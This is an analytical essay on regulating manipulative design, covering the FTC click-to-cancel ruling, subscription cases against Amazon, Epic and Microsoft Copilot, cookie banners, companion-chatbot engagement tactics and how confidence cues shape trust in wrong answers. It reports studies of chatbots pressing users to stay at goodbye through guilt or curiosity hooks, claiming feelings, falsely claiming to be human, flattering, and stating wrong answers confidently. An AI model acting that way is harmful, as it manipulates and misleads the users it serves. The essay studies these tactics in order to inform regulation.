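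The court held that the omission had denied businesses a proper chance to take part. It declined to save individual provisions because the error affected the entire rule. According to DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, the judges added that they did not endorse unfair or deceptive subscription practices. Bode (2026), in *click to cancel*, blames a wider political effort to make American regulators powerless. The Republican commission's defence of the rule doesn't fit that account very well. The ruling leaves the FTC free to try again with the proper analysis, so it is poor evidence that courts object to design rules as such.

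Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding* notes that the decision reinstated the original 1973 version of the federal rule. Steptoe's *FTC Reopens Negative Option Marketing Rulemaking, Seeks Comments by April 13, 2026* (2026) explains that this version covers product-of-the-month clubs, in which a seller ships goods and bills for them unless the customer refuses in time. It does not help someone trying to cancel a streaming service or a chatbot plan.

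The FTC restarted its negative option rulemaking on 11 March 2026. According to Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026), the agency included no draft rule in its notice and asked whether education, guidance and existing laws might be enough. Comments were due by 13 April, according to Gibson Dunn's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur* (2026).

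In the meantime, enforcement relies on the remaining tools, which National Law Review's *FTC Seeks Resuscitate Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026) lists as state automatic-renewal laws, a telemarketing rule and ROSCA. New York City adopted its own click-to-cancel rules in July 2026, as Bode reports. The FTC still brings subscription cases. In October 2026, according to the *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (October 13, 2026)*, a law firm's newsletter, the agency and two states sued a contact lens retailer under ROSCA and other laws, alleging, among other things, that the company did not properly disclose how to cancel automatic refills.

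ROSCA requires a "simple" way to cancel, and a company can argue at length over whether six clicks are simple. The lost rule would have compared cancelling with signing up, so a company with a two-click sign-up would have had trouble defending a six-click cancellation. This difference matters for chatbot laws, and the exit rule that JCOTS proposed for Virginia relies on a similar comparison.

### What changed for users

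Enforcement has recovered a good deal of money. By June 2025 the FTC had sent Fortnite players roughly $200 million in about 1.6 million payments, and the Amazon refunds are several times larger. There is less evidence on whether enforcement has made interfaces fairer for later customers.

Amazon told Axios that it had already made the changes the order required, in a number of cases years earlier (*Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit*). If so, the settlement improved few screens. However, according to the FTC's complaint, Amazon changed its cancellation process in about April 2023, two months before the suit, because of pressure from the agency. In Europe, Amazon had introduced two-click cancellation in July 2022 after talks with the European Commission and national consumer authorities.

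These dates suggest that the investigations changed Amazon's design and that the order mainly stops the company from changing it back. They also show that Amazon could make it easy to cancel in one market while keeping it hard in another, so customers outside a regulator's reach may gain nothing for some time.

Epic similarly said when it settled that it had already introduced hold-to-confirm purchases, instant cancellation and self-service refunds. An investigation that lasts for years gives a company time to fix the design before anyone orders it to. It also makes the order's effect hard to measure, because a before-and-after comparison has to start from the regulator's first letter, which is usually secret.

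The evidence is slightly clearer on how much the designs affected customers. Business Insider reported in 2022, citing internal documents, that Prime cancellations fell by 14% at one point after Amazon introduced the Iliad process. The FTC's announcement includes no corresponding figure for the period after Amazon simplified the process.

Cookie banners allow better comparisons because researchers can check thousands of sites. Their studies show that the GDPR's design standard mostly produced more banners rather than lawful ones. Martin Degeling and colleagues found that the share of popular websites across the EU with a cookie notice rose from 46% to 62% over about five months as the GDPR took effect in May 2018. In 2020, Midas Nouwens and colleagues examined banners from the five most common suppliers on the 10,000 most popular sites in the UK. Only 11.8% met three basic conditions for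 lawful consent: no pre-ticked boxes, refusal as easy as acceptance, and consent through an explicit act.

Direct pressure did better. In 2021 the Austrian privacy group noyb sent more than 500 companies draft complaints about their banners, with instructions for fixing them and a month to comply. By its count, the companies corrected 42% of the violations in that time, but 82% of the companies still had at least one left. Noyb chose the targets and scored the results itself, so the figures are a rough guide. The French fine against Google had a wider effect. In April 2022 Google began adding a "Reject all" button to its banners, starting on YouTube in France and then extending it to the rest of Europe.

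Enforcement can have only a limited effect on users' choices. Nouwens and colleagues found, in a small experiment, that removing the reject button from a banner's first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, so restoring it might change the outcome for about a fifth of visitors. Farronato and colleagues found that people accepted all cookies more than half the time even on banners with no dark patterns. Their volunteers had chosen to install a research extension and may be less wary than most people, but a fair banner evidently does not lead most users to refuse. Some don't mind tracking, and others presumably click whatever closes the banner.

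Some companies have replaced a banned pattern with a different kind of pressure. In November 2023, after European rulings undercut its other legal grounds for tracking people for advertising, Meta made Facebook and Instagram users in Europe choose between accepting the tracking and paying a monthly fee. Refusing no longer took extra clicks, but it cost money, which a rule requiring equal accept and refuse buttons does not address. The European Commission fined Meta €200 million for this in April 2025, under a separate law on large digital companies. If regulators banned chatbots from pressuring users to stay when they say goodbye, a company could respond similarly, for example by charging more for a version without that pressure.

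Other companies continue to use patterns that no regulator has yet challenged. In 2024 the Dutch consumer authority fined Epic about €1.1 million for pressuring children to buy, partly through misleading countdown timers in Fortnite's shop. The fine shows how narrow a case about accidental purchases can be, though it is not evidence that Epic turned to timers because of the American order. Luguri and Strahilevitz found in experiments that urgency messages did not increase sign-ups among adults, so the Dutch case depends on children being easier to rush.

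Dark patterns remained common after several years of enforcement. In early 2024, consumer agencies from more than 20 countries checked 642 websites and apps that sold subscriptions. They found at least one possible dark pattern on 76% of them and more than one on 67%. A single check can't show whether dark patterns were becoming more or less common, but these results make it unlikely that a few well-known penalties had deterred most other companies from using them.

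### First uses against AI products

In the leading case so far involving an AI product, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft in October 2025 over how it sold its Copilot assistant to home subscribers of Microsoft 365, the package that includes Word and Excel. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, Microsoft added Copilot and raised the annual price of the Personal plan from A$109 to A$159 and the Family plan from A$139 to A$179. It told about 2.7 million subscribers with automatic renewal that they would pay the higher price unless they cancelled.

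Subscribers could also choose a "Classic" plan, which kept the old features at the old price, without Copilot. Microsoft's two emails and blog post did not mention it, and subscribers could find it only by selecting "Cancel subscription" and continuing to the next page. Someone who valued Word too much to risk cancelling would not have seen the offer. The regulator relied heavily on reports from consumers who came across the cheaper plan after starting to cancel.

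The case shows how a default and a hidden option can reinforce each other. Subscribers who did nothing were renewed on the more expensive plan, and the design hid the option to keep the cheaper one. If all 2.7 million subscribers had paid the new annual price once, they would have paid an extra A$108 million to A$135 million in total. That is an upper bound on the loss, since some people wanted Copilot and others found the Classic plan or left.

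Ten days after the suit began, Microsoft apologised to subscribers, acknowledged that its communication had fallen short of its own standards, and offered refunds, according to Dudley-Nicholson's *Microsoft offers refunds to 3 million Australians after AI subscription confusion*. The refund was opt-in. Customers who switched to Classic got money back, while those who did nothing stayed on their current plan, according to iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*. People who had overlooked the cheaper plan could easily overlook the refund too.

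The case continued after the apology. Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices* (2026), a law firm's account from July, reports that Microsoft had filed a defence and the court had yet to decide. Microsoft admits that the emails and the post left out the Classic plan. It argues that software subscribers expect changes, that Classic was a temporary "retention offer" for people who were already leaving, and that its emails told customers how to manage or cancel their subscriptions. It also points to a support article and a blog post from January 2025 that mentioned the plan.

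Maddocks doubts these arguments will succeed, because Australian courts judge a message by the overall impression it leaves on an ordinary consumer. An email that presents two choices and leaves out a cheaper third can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. The maximum penalty for each breach is the greatest of A$50 million, three times the benefit gained, or, if the court cannot determine that benefit, 30% of the company's adjusted turnover during the breach period.

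Regulators elsewhere have followed. Italy's competition authority opened an investigation into the price rise and the quiet addition of AI tools (Clubic, *Microsoft sous enquête en Italie pour avoir augmenté le prix*, 2026), and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority opened its own on 29 July 2026. *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the price of a Personal plan as £84.99 a year with Copilot and £59.99 without.

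These regulators do not need to assess Copilot's outputs. They can apply ordinary consumer law to an AI product's price, renewal terms and cancellation page as they would to a gym's. They have much less experience applying it to designs that operate inside the conversation, where users may lose time, sleep or judgement without spending any money.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to hand over information about chatbots that act as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Many of its questions are about design. It asked how the companies make money from users' engagement, develop and approve characters, and test for harm before and after release, and what they do to limit harm to children. The answers could reveal whether a company tunes its chatbot to prolong conversations, which outsiders can only infer from the chatbot's replies.

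The FTC opened the inquiry under its power to study an industry, so it hasn't accused anyone of breaking the law and can't impose a penalty or require a redesign through the inquiry alone. It may use what it learns to bring cases later, but such studies can take years. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video streaming companies in December 2020 and published its findings in September 2024. Some states have moved faster by suing chatbot companies.

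## How chatbots prolong use and encourage attachment

Companion apps make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so their makers usually gain when people stay longer and come back more often. A chatbot can keep customers through conversation as well as through the buttons and forms that websites use. Researchers have tested only a few of these conversational methods, and most of their experiments measure extra use, which is easier to count than harm.

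The simplest tactic is to discourage the user from leaving when she says goodbye. The chatbot can appeal to guilt, by telling her that it needs her, or to curiosity, by mentioning something it hasn't told her yet. Unprompted questions in the middle of a conversation also encourage her to continue. Joshi and colleagues note that Claude and ChatGPT often end an answer with a follow-up question or a suggested next step, and that ChatGPT has recently added teasers, which offer to reveal something if the user wants to hear it. In 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots*, Michal Luria, one of the researchers, compares these prompts to the infinite scroll of social media.

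Other tactics build attachment over a longer period. A companion may claim feelings or experiences, for example by telling the user which parts of a film it liked. The companion app Replika promises new users "a companion that truly cares". Another app, Kindroid, has created social media accounts for its companions, where paying users can post in the companion's name.

A chatbot with memory can also bring up things the user confided weeks ago. The same detail can comfort her or pressure her to keep chatting at different times. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) reports that users describe both welcome continuity and unwanted reminders. It treats whether, when and how a companion should use its memory as separate design choices.

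Unpredictable rewards keep people coming back because the next attempt might bring one, as with a slot machine. Chatbot replies naturally vary, so every chatbot has a little of this effect. Replika's daily streaks are a more ordinary reward scheme, in which users who log in on consecutive days earn credit for things like clothes for their companion. Replika also provides an example of paid intimacy. According to a 2024 complaint that Joshi and colleagues cite, it sent a user blurred "romantic selfies" that only paying customers could open, and the chatbot then suggested that the two of them might upgrade together someday.

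### The 37 patterns

Joshi and colleagues sort their 37 dark patterns into five groups. They began with patterns that other researchers had described in websites, games and robots, kept those that could apply to chatbots, and looked for examples. Their list therefore includes both things that chatbots already do and things that companies could make them do, which the table shows separately.

| Group | Observed example | Possible, but without a reported case |
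|---|---|---|
| Data and memory exploitation | Meta AI gives users no way to opt out of training on their chats | Building hidden address books from the people users mention |
| Informationally misleading design | A Meta chatbot repeatedly assured a 76-year-old man that it was a real woman | None, since each pattern in the group has a reported example |
| User autonomy compromised for engagement | Teasers at the end of ChatGPT's answers | Making replies more random on purpose, so that rewards become less predictable |
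| False social and emotional connection | An app called Cute AI labels its exit button "still leave cruelly" | Timing adverts for moments when a user is vulnerable |
| Incentivized and coercive monetization | Replika's blurred selfies | Charging users to keep memories or a persona they already have |

The taxonomy is a useful checklist for an inspector, but it doesn't measure how common any pattern is. It also includes behaviour that many people would consider helpful. When the researchers asked about furniture for a particular design style, ChatGPT and Claude asked for the room's dimensions, which the taxonomy counts as pressing users to reveal more than they intended. A human furniture adviser would ask the same thing. Joshi and colleagues accept that users may want some of these features and that many become worrying only in combination. They would rule out a few entirely, including hidden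 purchases and playing on users' emotions.

### What happens after a goodbye

A goodbye is a clear signal to the software that the user is about to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two newer datasets. The share rose with conversation length and passed half in some of the longest conversations.

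The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with each app's chatbot and then sent a farewell. The researchers collected 200 replies to the farewell per app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one manipulative tactic. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness service run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies.

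About a third of the manipulative replies suggested the user was leaving too soon. About a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, and these followed roughly 8% of all goodbyes in the five apps.

Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressing them to stay, but the audit can't show why the other apps so often do press them. The researchers talked to popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and some of those characters were presumably written for dramatic role-play. A character who grabs the user's arm to stop them from leaving may be following the story rather than a company's plan to keep customers.

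To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues built a companion chatbot on GPT-4 and had 1,161 adults talk to it for 15 minutes. Each person then sent a goodbye and received one of six replies at random, five of which were manipulative and came from the audit. People could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

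| Reply to the goodbye | Average seconds spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Curiosity: one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint: grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Neglect: "I need you" | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

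All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer than the plain goodbye did. Because people were randomly assigned to replies, the difference in wording must have caused the difference in time. The paper's headline figure of up to 14 times more engagement most closely matches the increase in messages, since time rose about sixfold at most.

Curiosity accounted for much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply. Anger helped explain the extra messages after each of the five replies, because some people stayed to complain. Enjoyment and guilt did not explain why people stayed, though 15 minutes with a new chatbot may be too short for guilt to develop. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which participants kept writing after a manipulative reply. In three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave, and in over 40% they answered politely, as they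 might with a person.

The screen showed a prominent "End Conversation" button right after the chatbot's reply, although pressing it brought up a request to confirm. People still stayed because of what the chatbot said, so the easy exit that JCOTS proposes for Virginia would leave much of this effect in place.

A third experiment, with a nationally representative sample of 1,160 Americans, tested only the curiosity reply. It worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so the tactic doesn't require a long relationship with the user.

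Clingy and controlling replies made people want to quit the app, so companies might drop those tactics without a law (see the last column of the table). The curiosity reply did not have this effect, though people rated it more manipulative than a plain goodbye. Market pressure is thus weakest against the tactic that works best, as it was against the mild dark patterns that Luguri and Strahilevitz tested.

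These experiments show that wording can prolong use by about a minute among paid participants who were new to the chatbot. They did not measure whether the extra time harmed anyone, or whether the same reply would still prolong use among long-term users.

### How often general chatbots use such tactics

The audit covered companion apps, but more people use general assistants. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and Google with 660 prompts covering six categories of dark pattern. Three AI models judged the 9,240 replies. On average, 48% of the replies contained the dark pattern the prompt was testing for. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate, at 30%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B had the highest, at 61%.

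The category closest to this section's subject is "user retention", which averaged 77% and ranged from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. It counts attempts to create a sense of friendship with the user, especially in ways that misrepresent what a chatbot is, so a model could score badly by agreeing to be someone's friend. Despite its name, the category does not count pleas to stay.

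The 48% figure does not describe ordinary conversations, because the researchers designed the prompts to provoke dark patterns, sent each as a single message, and could not systematically test the hidden instructions that companies add in their own products. They also counted harmful content, such as advice for committing crimes, as a dark pattern, although few regulators would call that interface design.

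All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, and their makers have since released several newer generations, so the scores can't rank today's chatbots. A more lasting result is that models from the same developer tended to score alike, which suggests that a company's training choices influence how manipulative its chatbot is. A newer benchmark, ImpactBench, simulates conversations of many turns and assesses outcomes for people as well as the model's words, according to *AI Watchdog*.

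### Whether users notice

Regulators could rely more on complaints and on people switching products if users could spot these tactics. For *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2026), Shi, Xiao and colleagues showed 34 people eleven scenarios, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one, and asked what they noticed and which reply they preferred. Participants readily objected to false authority, sexualised role-play, invasions of privacy and signs of a commercial agenda. They often accepted flattery, politeness and long-windedness as normal chatbot behaviour, particularly when they were concentrating on a task or doubted their own judgement.

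Some people who recognised a manipulative reply still preferred it, because they found it comforting, convenient or entertaining. The sample is too small to say how common this is. Participants were also given a neutral reply for comparison, which made manipulation easier to notice than it would be at home.

In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, 150 people had live conversations with a chatbot about planning a trip and researching a work presentation, both of which included scripted manipulative replies. Four in five participants flagged none of these replies. Participants flagged flattery only 4% of the time and followed the chatbot's recommendation in 77% of the cases involving it. Warnings shown at the moment of manipulation reduced how often people followed the recommendations from 71.7% to 53.7%, but did not make them better at flagging manipulation. The study did not measure how long people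 kept using the chatbot. But if users rarely notice flattery, a regulator that relies on complaints will mostly receive reports of cruder tactics.

### Voice and warmth over several weeks

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tested whether a voice changes how people use a chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and also assigned people to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked.

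Daily use averaged 4.35 minutes with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. The voice versions caused longer use, but the trial doesn't show how much of the increase came from the voice itself, because each voice version also had its own standing instructions, which changed what the chatbot said as well as how it sounded. Some of the extra time may have been spent listening.

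The trial does not show that voice harmed people. Among participants who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, voice users finished slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on it than text users. This comparison is unreliable, because the assigned version affected how long people used the chatbot, so comparing people with equal use partly undoes the random assignment. The advantages of voice faded among heavy users. Heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less and reported more compulsive use than heavy users of text.

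Trial participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day finished the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less. But they chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, and a person who is becoming lonelier may well talk more, so this pattern doesn't establish that chatbots cause loneliness. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT made people more or less lonely overall.

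At equal levels of use, people assigned to personal topics ended the study slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than people who chose their own topics. Among heavy users, non-personal topics were associated with greater dependence. A law limited to romance and emotional support might therefore miss people who come to depend on a chatbot for everyday questions.

To set a limit on warmth, a regulator would want trials that change one trait of a chatbot and keep the rest the same. Such trials are still rare, but *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes one that comes close. The researchers used a steering vector, which adjusts a model's internal calculations to strengthen or weaken a trait, to make the AI seek or avoid a relationship with the user. They varied the strength of the adjustment over 20 daily sessions.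 They also randomly varied whether the AI was personalised and whether people discussed emotional or political subjects.

The effects depended on how strong the trait was and how long people had been exposed to it. A trial like this could help a regulator decide how friendly a default personality should be. But the regulator would still have to decide which outcome a limit on friendliness is meant to prevent, because the trial tracked changes in users' preferences, among other things, and liking a chatbot more is not in itself a harm.

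### Companion use and well-being

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle, and analysed the 155 who finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the reported effect on their relationships. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one week and two weeks, but not at the end.

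*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, in a follow-up four weeks after the trial, the word games were more habit-forming than Replika. It notes that this complicates the idea that companions are inherently addictive. It does, but word games are a demanding comparison because they also offer daily novelty and rewards for returning. A product can be less habit-forming than Wordle and still be a problem for some of its users.

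The trial's participants had joined a paid study rather than sought out a companion, and the researchers asked them not to tell Replika anything sensitive, which may have kept them from becoming attached. With 155 people, the trial could also have missed a modest effect or a serious one in a small minority.

People who saw Replika as more human-like reported larger, mostly positive effects on their relationships with family and friends. The researchers did not vary how human the chatbot seemed, so this is a correlation within the Replika group. It gives some reason to test human-like cues, but it is poor evidence that removing them would protect anyone.

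Evidence from people who chose a companion themselves is less reassuring, but it is also correlational. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy users at the start tended to remain heavy users, and sustained use was associated with lower well-being. Heavier users spent less time with other people in person, which statistically accounted for most of that association.

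The link through sustained use was small. A difference of one standard deviation in early use corresponded to a drop of only 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations in later well-being. The researchers accounted for people's well-being at the start, but they measured later chatbot use and time with other people in the same survey, so they can't tell whether the chatbot displaced friends or people who had lost friends turned to the chatbot. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not complete the second survey, and they may differ from those who did.

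Some participants in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average as after other messages. Claims by the chatbot to be sentient also predicted longer conversations. A declaration of love might keep someone talking, but a person who is already absorbed in a conversation is also more likely to make or invite one. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to randomly vary whether the chatbot declares love, which would be hard to justify with people at risk of delusions.

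The randomised evidence supports only the claim that particular wordings and more expressive versions of a chatbot make people use it longer. The findings that link chatbots to loneliness and lower well-being come from comparing people who chose to use them more with people who chose to use them less. This doesn't make the harm unlikely, because three-week trials of ordinary adults are badly suited to finding rare crises or damage that builds up over a year.

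### Relief from loneliness and the cost of restrictions

There is also evidence that companions help. In an earlier study, 314 people talked to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. De Freitas and colleagues report that such conversations can ease loneliness, mainly because people feel heard. Fang and colleagues cite other research in which short-term chatbot use reduced loneliness and may have helped prevent suicides.

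Guingrich and Graziano's null result does not necessarily contradict this. A conversation could relieve loneliness for an evening without changing how lonely someone is in general, and their questionnaire measured general feelings, such as no longer being close to anyone. People may also benefit more from a companion they want. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) draws on a 28-day randomised trial of ChatGPT and reports that the advantage appeared only for people who chose such support. It also reports that using AI for support shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen it. If both findings hold, trials that assign companions to people who did not want one will understate the benefit to those who seek them out, and may also understate attachment.

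*Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) rejects the stereotype of companion chatbot users as people who can't manage human relationships. The research it reviews finds that people value a companion because it is reliable and affirming and carries no risk of rejection. Companions often add to human relationships instead of replacing them, and help people through bereavement, stress or periods when they have few others to turn to. Most users know that the chatbot isn't a person and find the conversations meaningful anyway. The paper also supports regulation, partly because of several deaths that followed intense chatbot use. It treats those deaths as signs of how serious harm could happen, not as proof that companions generally cause it.

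Restricting a chatbot can hurt users who are already attached to it. When Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, some users reacted with something like grief, and 404 Media reports that some had mental health crises. OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o, an older model with a warmer tone, caused similar distress, and one user called it "a slow motion death of a 2-year bond". These reactions show how strong the attachment had become, which is a reason to limit it in new users and to avoid switching features off overnight for existing ones. A law could give companies time to phase a feature out and require them to warn users first.

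How much lonely users would lose also depends on which feature the law restricts. Banning guilt or curiosity hooks at goodbye would take little from them, because enjoyment did not explain why people stayed, and a chatbot can be kind without pressuring users to stay. They would lose much more if the law restricted memory or warmth. For example, a user who feels heard partly because the chatbot remembers her mother's illness would have to explain it again every night. Letting users choose which remembered subjects the chatbot may raise would probably preserve more of the benefit than banning memory, but it would protect only people who use the control.

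## How interface and tone lead users to trust wrong answers

A chatbot that puts no pressure on anyone can still harm people who believe its wrong answers. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) wrote two chatbot replies about labetalol, a blood pressure drug. One gave the usual starting dose of 100 mg twice a day, and the other gave 500 mg. Both were fluent and told the reader to consult a health professional. The experiment also covered a houseplant and a physics problem. Across the three topics, participants rated the right answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and the wrong ones 3.63.

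Companies decide how a chatbot's answers look and sound. They can make it express doubt, explain its answers, link to sources or talk like a friend, and they can make users think about a question before seeing the answer. A regulator could require or forbid any of these design choices without writing rules about particular topics, but would first need to know which of them help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

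### Measuring reliance

Overreliance can be measured as the chance that a user accepts an answer when it is wrong, and *underreliance* as the chance that a user rejects an answer when it is right. A design change usually affects both, because changes that make people more suspicious of wrong answers tend to make them more suspicious of right ones too.

Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 questions, and users who reject its answer work out their own and are right half the time. At first, users accept 95% of the AI's right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. A new law then adds friction, which cuts these shares to 80% and 40%.

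| | Without friction | With friction |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (out of 80) | 76 | 64 |
| Wrong answers accepted (out of 20) | 14 | 8 |
| Answers rejected | 10 | 28 |
| Correct after rejecting the AI's answer | 5 | 14 |
| Total correct | 81 | 78 |

Overreliance falls from 70% to 40%, and yet users get three more questions wrong than before.

In general, let *p* be the share of questions the AI gets right, *a* the share of its right answers that users accept, *w* the share of its wrong answers that they accept, and *h* the share they get right after rejecting its answer. Overreliance is *w*, underreliance is 1 − *a*, and the share of questions that end correctly is

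*pa* + *h*(1 − *pa* − (1 − *p*)*w*).

The part in brackets is the share of answers that users reject. If friction lowers *a* by Δ*a* and *w* by Δ*w*, it improves the total only when

(1 − *p*) × *h* × Δ*w* > *p* × (1 − *h*) × Δ*a*.

In the example, the left side is 3 points and the right side is 6. The same friction would help overall if the AI were right less than two-thirds of the time. Friction also works better when *h* is high, so it suits questions that people can answer or look up for themselves.

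This calculation treats every mistake as equally harmful. In the example, friction stops users from accepting six AI errors but leads them to make nine more mistakes of their own, so it would still be worthwhile if accepting an AI error did more than one and a half times as much harm as a user's own mistake. That could be true where people would mostly do nothing on their own but a confident wrong answer leads them to do something drastic.

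The share of users who accept an AI's advice does not by itself show how many rely on it too much. *AI Watchdog* cites a trial of 6,474 people in which up to 79% followed a chatbot's advice on health, careers or relationships, but some of that advice was presumably good. Even when an answer is wrong, users who agree with it may have believed the same thing already. The best experiments therefore include a group that gets no help from the AI.

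### Stated uncertainty

Chatbots could reduce misplaced trust by telling users when they are unsure. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that the public models of the time rarely did so, even when they were wrong. When prompted to state their confidence, models gave confident answers that were wrong 47% of the time on average. The paper also found that the human raters whose ratings companies use to train models were biased against text that expresses uncertainty. Training on such ratings may teach a model to sound sure.

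*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested different expressions of uncertainty on 404 people answering medical questions. People relied less on wrong answers that came with "I'm not sure, but...", while an impersonal expression of uncertainty was less effective, according to a summary in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026). Virginia's proposed default without personal pronouns would rule out the more effective phrase.

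Villavicencio and colleagues tested visual displays of uncertainty. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions each, with an AI answer to each question. Half the answers were correct. One group saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a diagram with a score for each step in the reasoning, and a third saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red. A control group saw no uncertainty information.

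The red shading made people agree with the AI 73% of the time, compared with 67% in the control group. Perhaps a few red words made the rest of the answer look safe. The diagram made people click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because looking at it felt like checking the answer. None of the displays improved accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66% across the four groups.

These results partly reflect the quality of the scores. The researchers used an older, small model and ordinary methods of estimating uncertainty, which often overstate confidence. More accurate scores might help people more, but a law that only required displaying a score would still allow the kind that did not help.

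Warren and colleagues ran a much larger test with 5,151 American adults, who each looked at one screenshot of a chatbot conversation. The researchers added signs of high or low confidence to both right and wrong answers. People rated the high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and the low-confidence ones 3.62. They rated right answers above wrong ones by about the same amount. A reliable confidence label could therefore roughly double the difference in how people rate right and wrong answers, and an unreliable one could cancel it out. But these differences are small, and the experiment did not test what people would do with the advice.

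People also disagree about what a confidence score means. In interviews with eight chatbot users, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or matched the source. One said high confidence would mean the chatbot had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. A rule requiring confidence scores would have to define the number and set a standard for its accuracy, such as that answers marked 85% should be right about 85% of the time.

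### Explanations and source links

Most chatbots explain their answers without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured how these explanations affect people's reliance on the answers. They gave 308 people eight questions that most people get wrong without help, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An invented chatbot called Theta answered half the questions correctly. Its answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without three links to sources.

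The first two columns of figures below come from the experiment. The last two apply those acceptance rates to an AI that is right 50% or 80% of the time.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Users correct if the AI is right 50% of the time | Users correct if the AI is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 58.1% |
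| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 66.0% |
| Source links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 65.1% |
| Explanation and source links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 68.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, right or wrong. An explanation can look like a sign of competence, and few people check it line by line. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. That is true of a worked sum but usually not of a paragraph on drug interactions.

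Source links worked better. When answers had no explanation, adding links cut acceptance of wrong answers by ten percentage points and raised acceptance of right ones by six. Participants clicked a link in only about 28% of cases. They also rated answers with links as better justified and more useful.

The benefit in ordinary use is probably smaller, because chatbots usually explain their answers anyway. Adding links to an explanation reduced acceptance of wrong answers by only about six points. The links also made people more confident when the AI was wrong. When there was no explanation, average confidence rose from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale.

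The researchers had checked that every source was real and relevant, but commercial chatbots sometimes misrepresent a source or cite one that doesn't exist. A regulator could easily require links, but requiring that the links support the claims would be an output rule, because an inspector would have to read both the page and the answer to check.

The last two columns of the table show why a regulator shouldn't judge a design by overreliance alone. Links without an explanation produce the lowest overreliance, and they are the best choice if the AI is right half the time. If it is right 80% of the time, links with an explanation do better. The 80% result assumes that people would accept answers from a more accurate AI at the same rates, though they might learn to trust it more.

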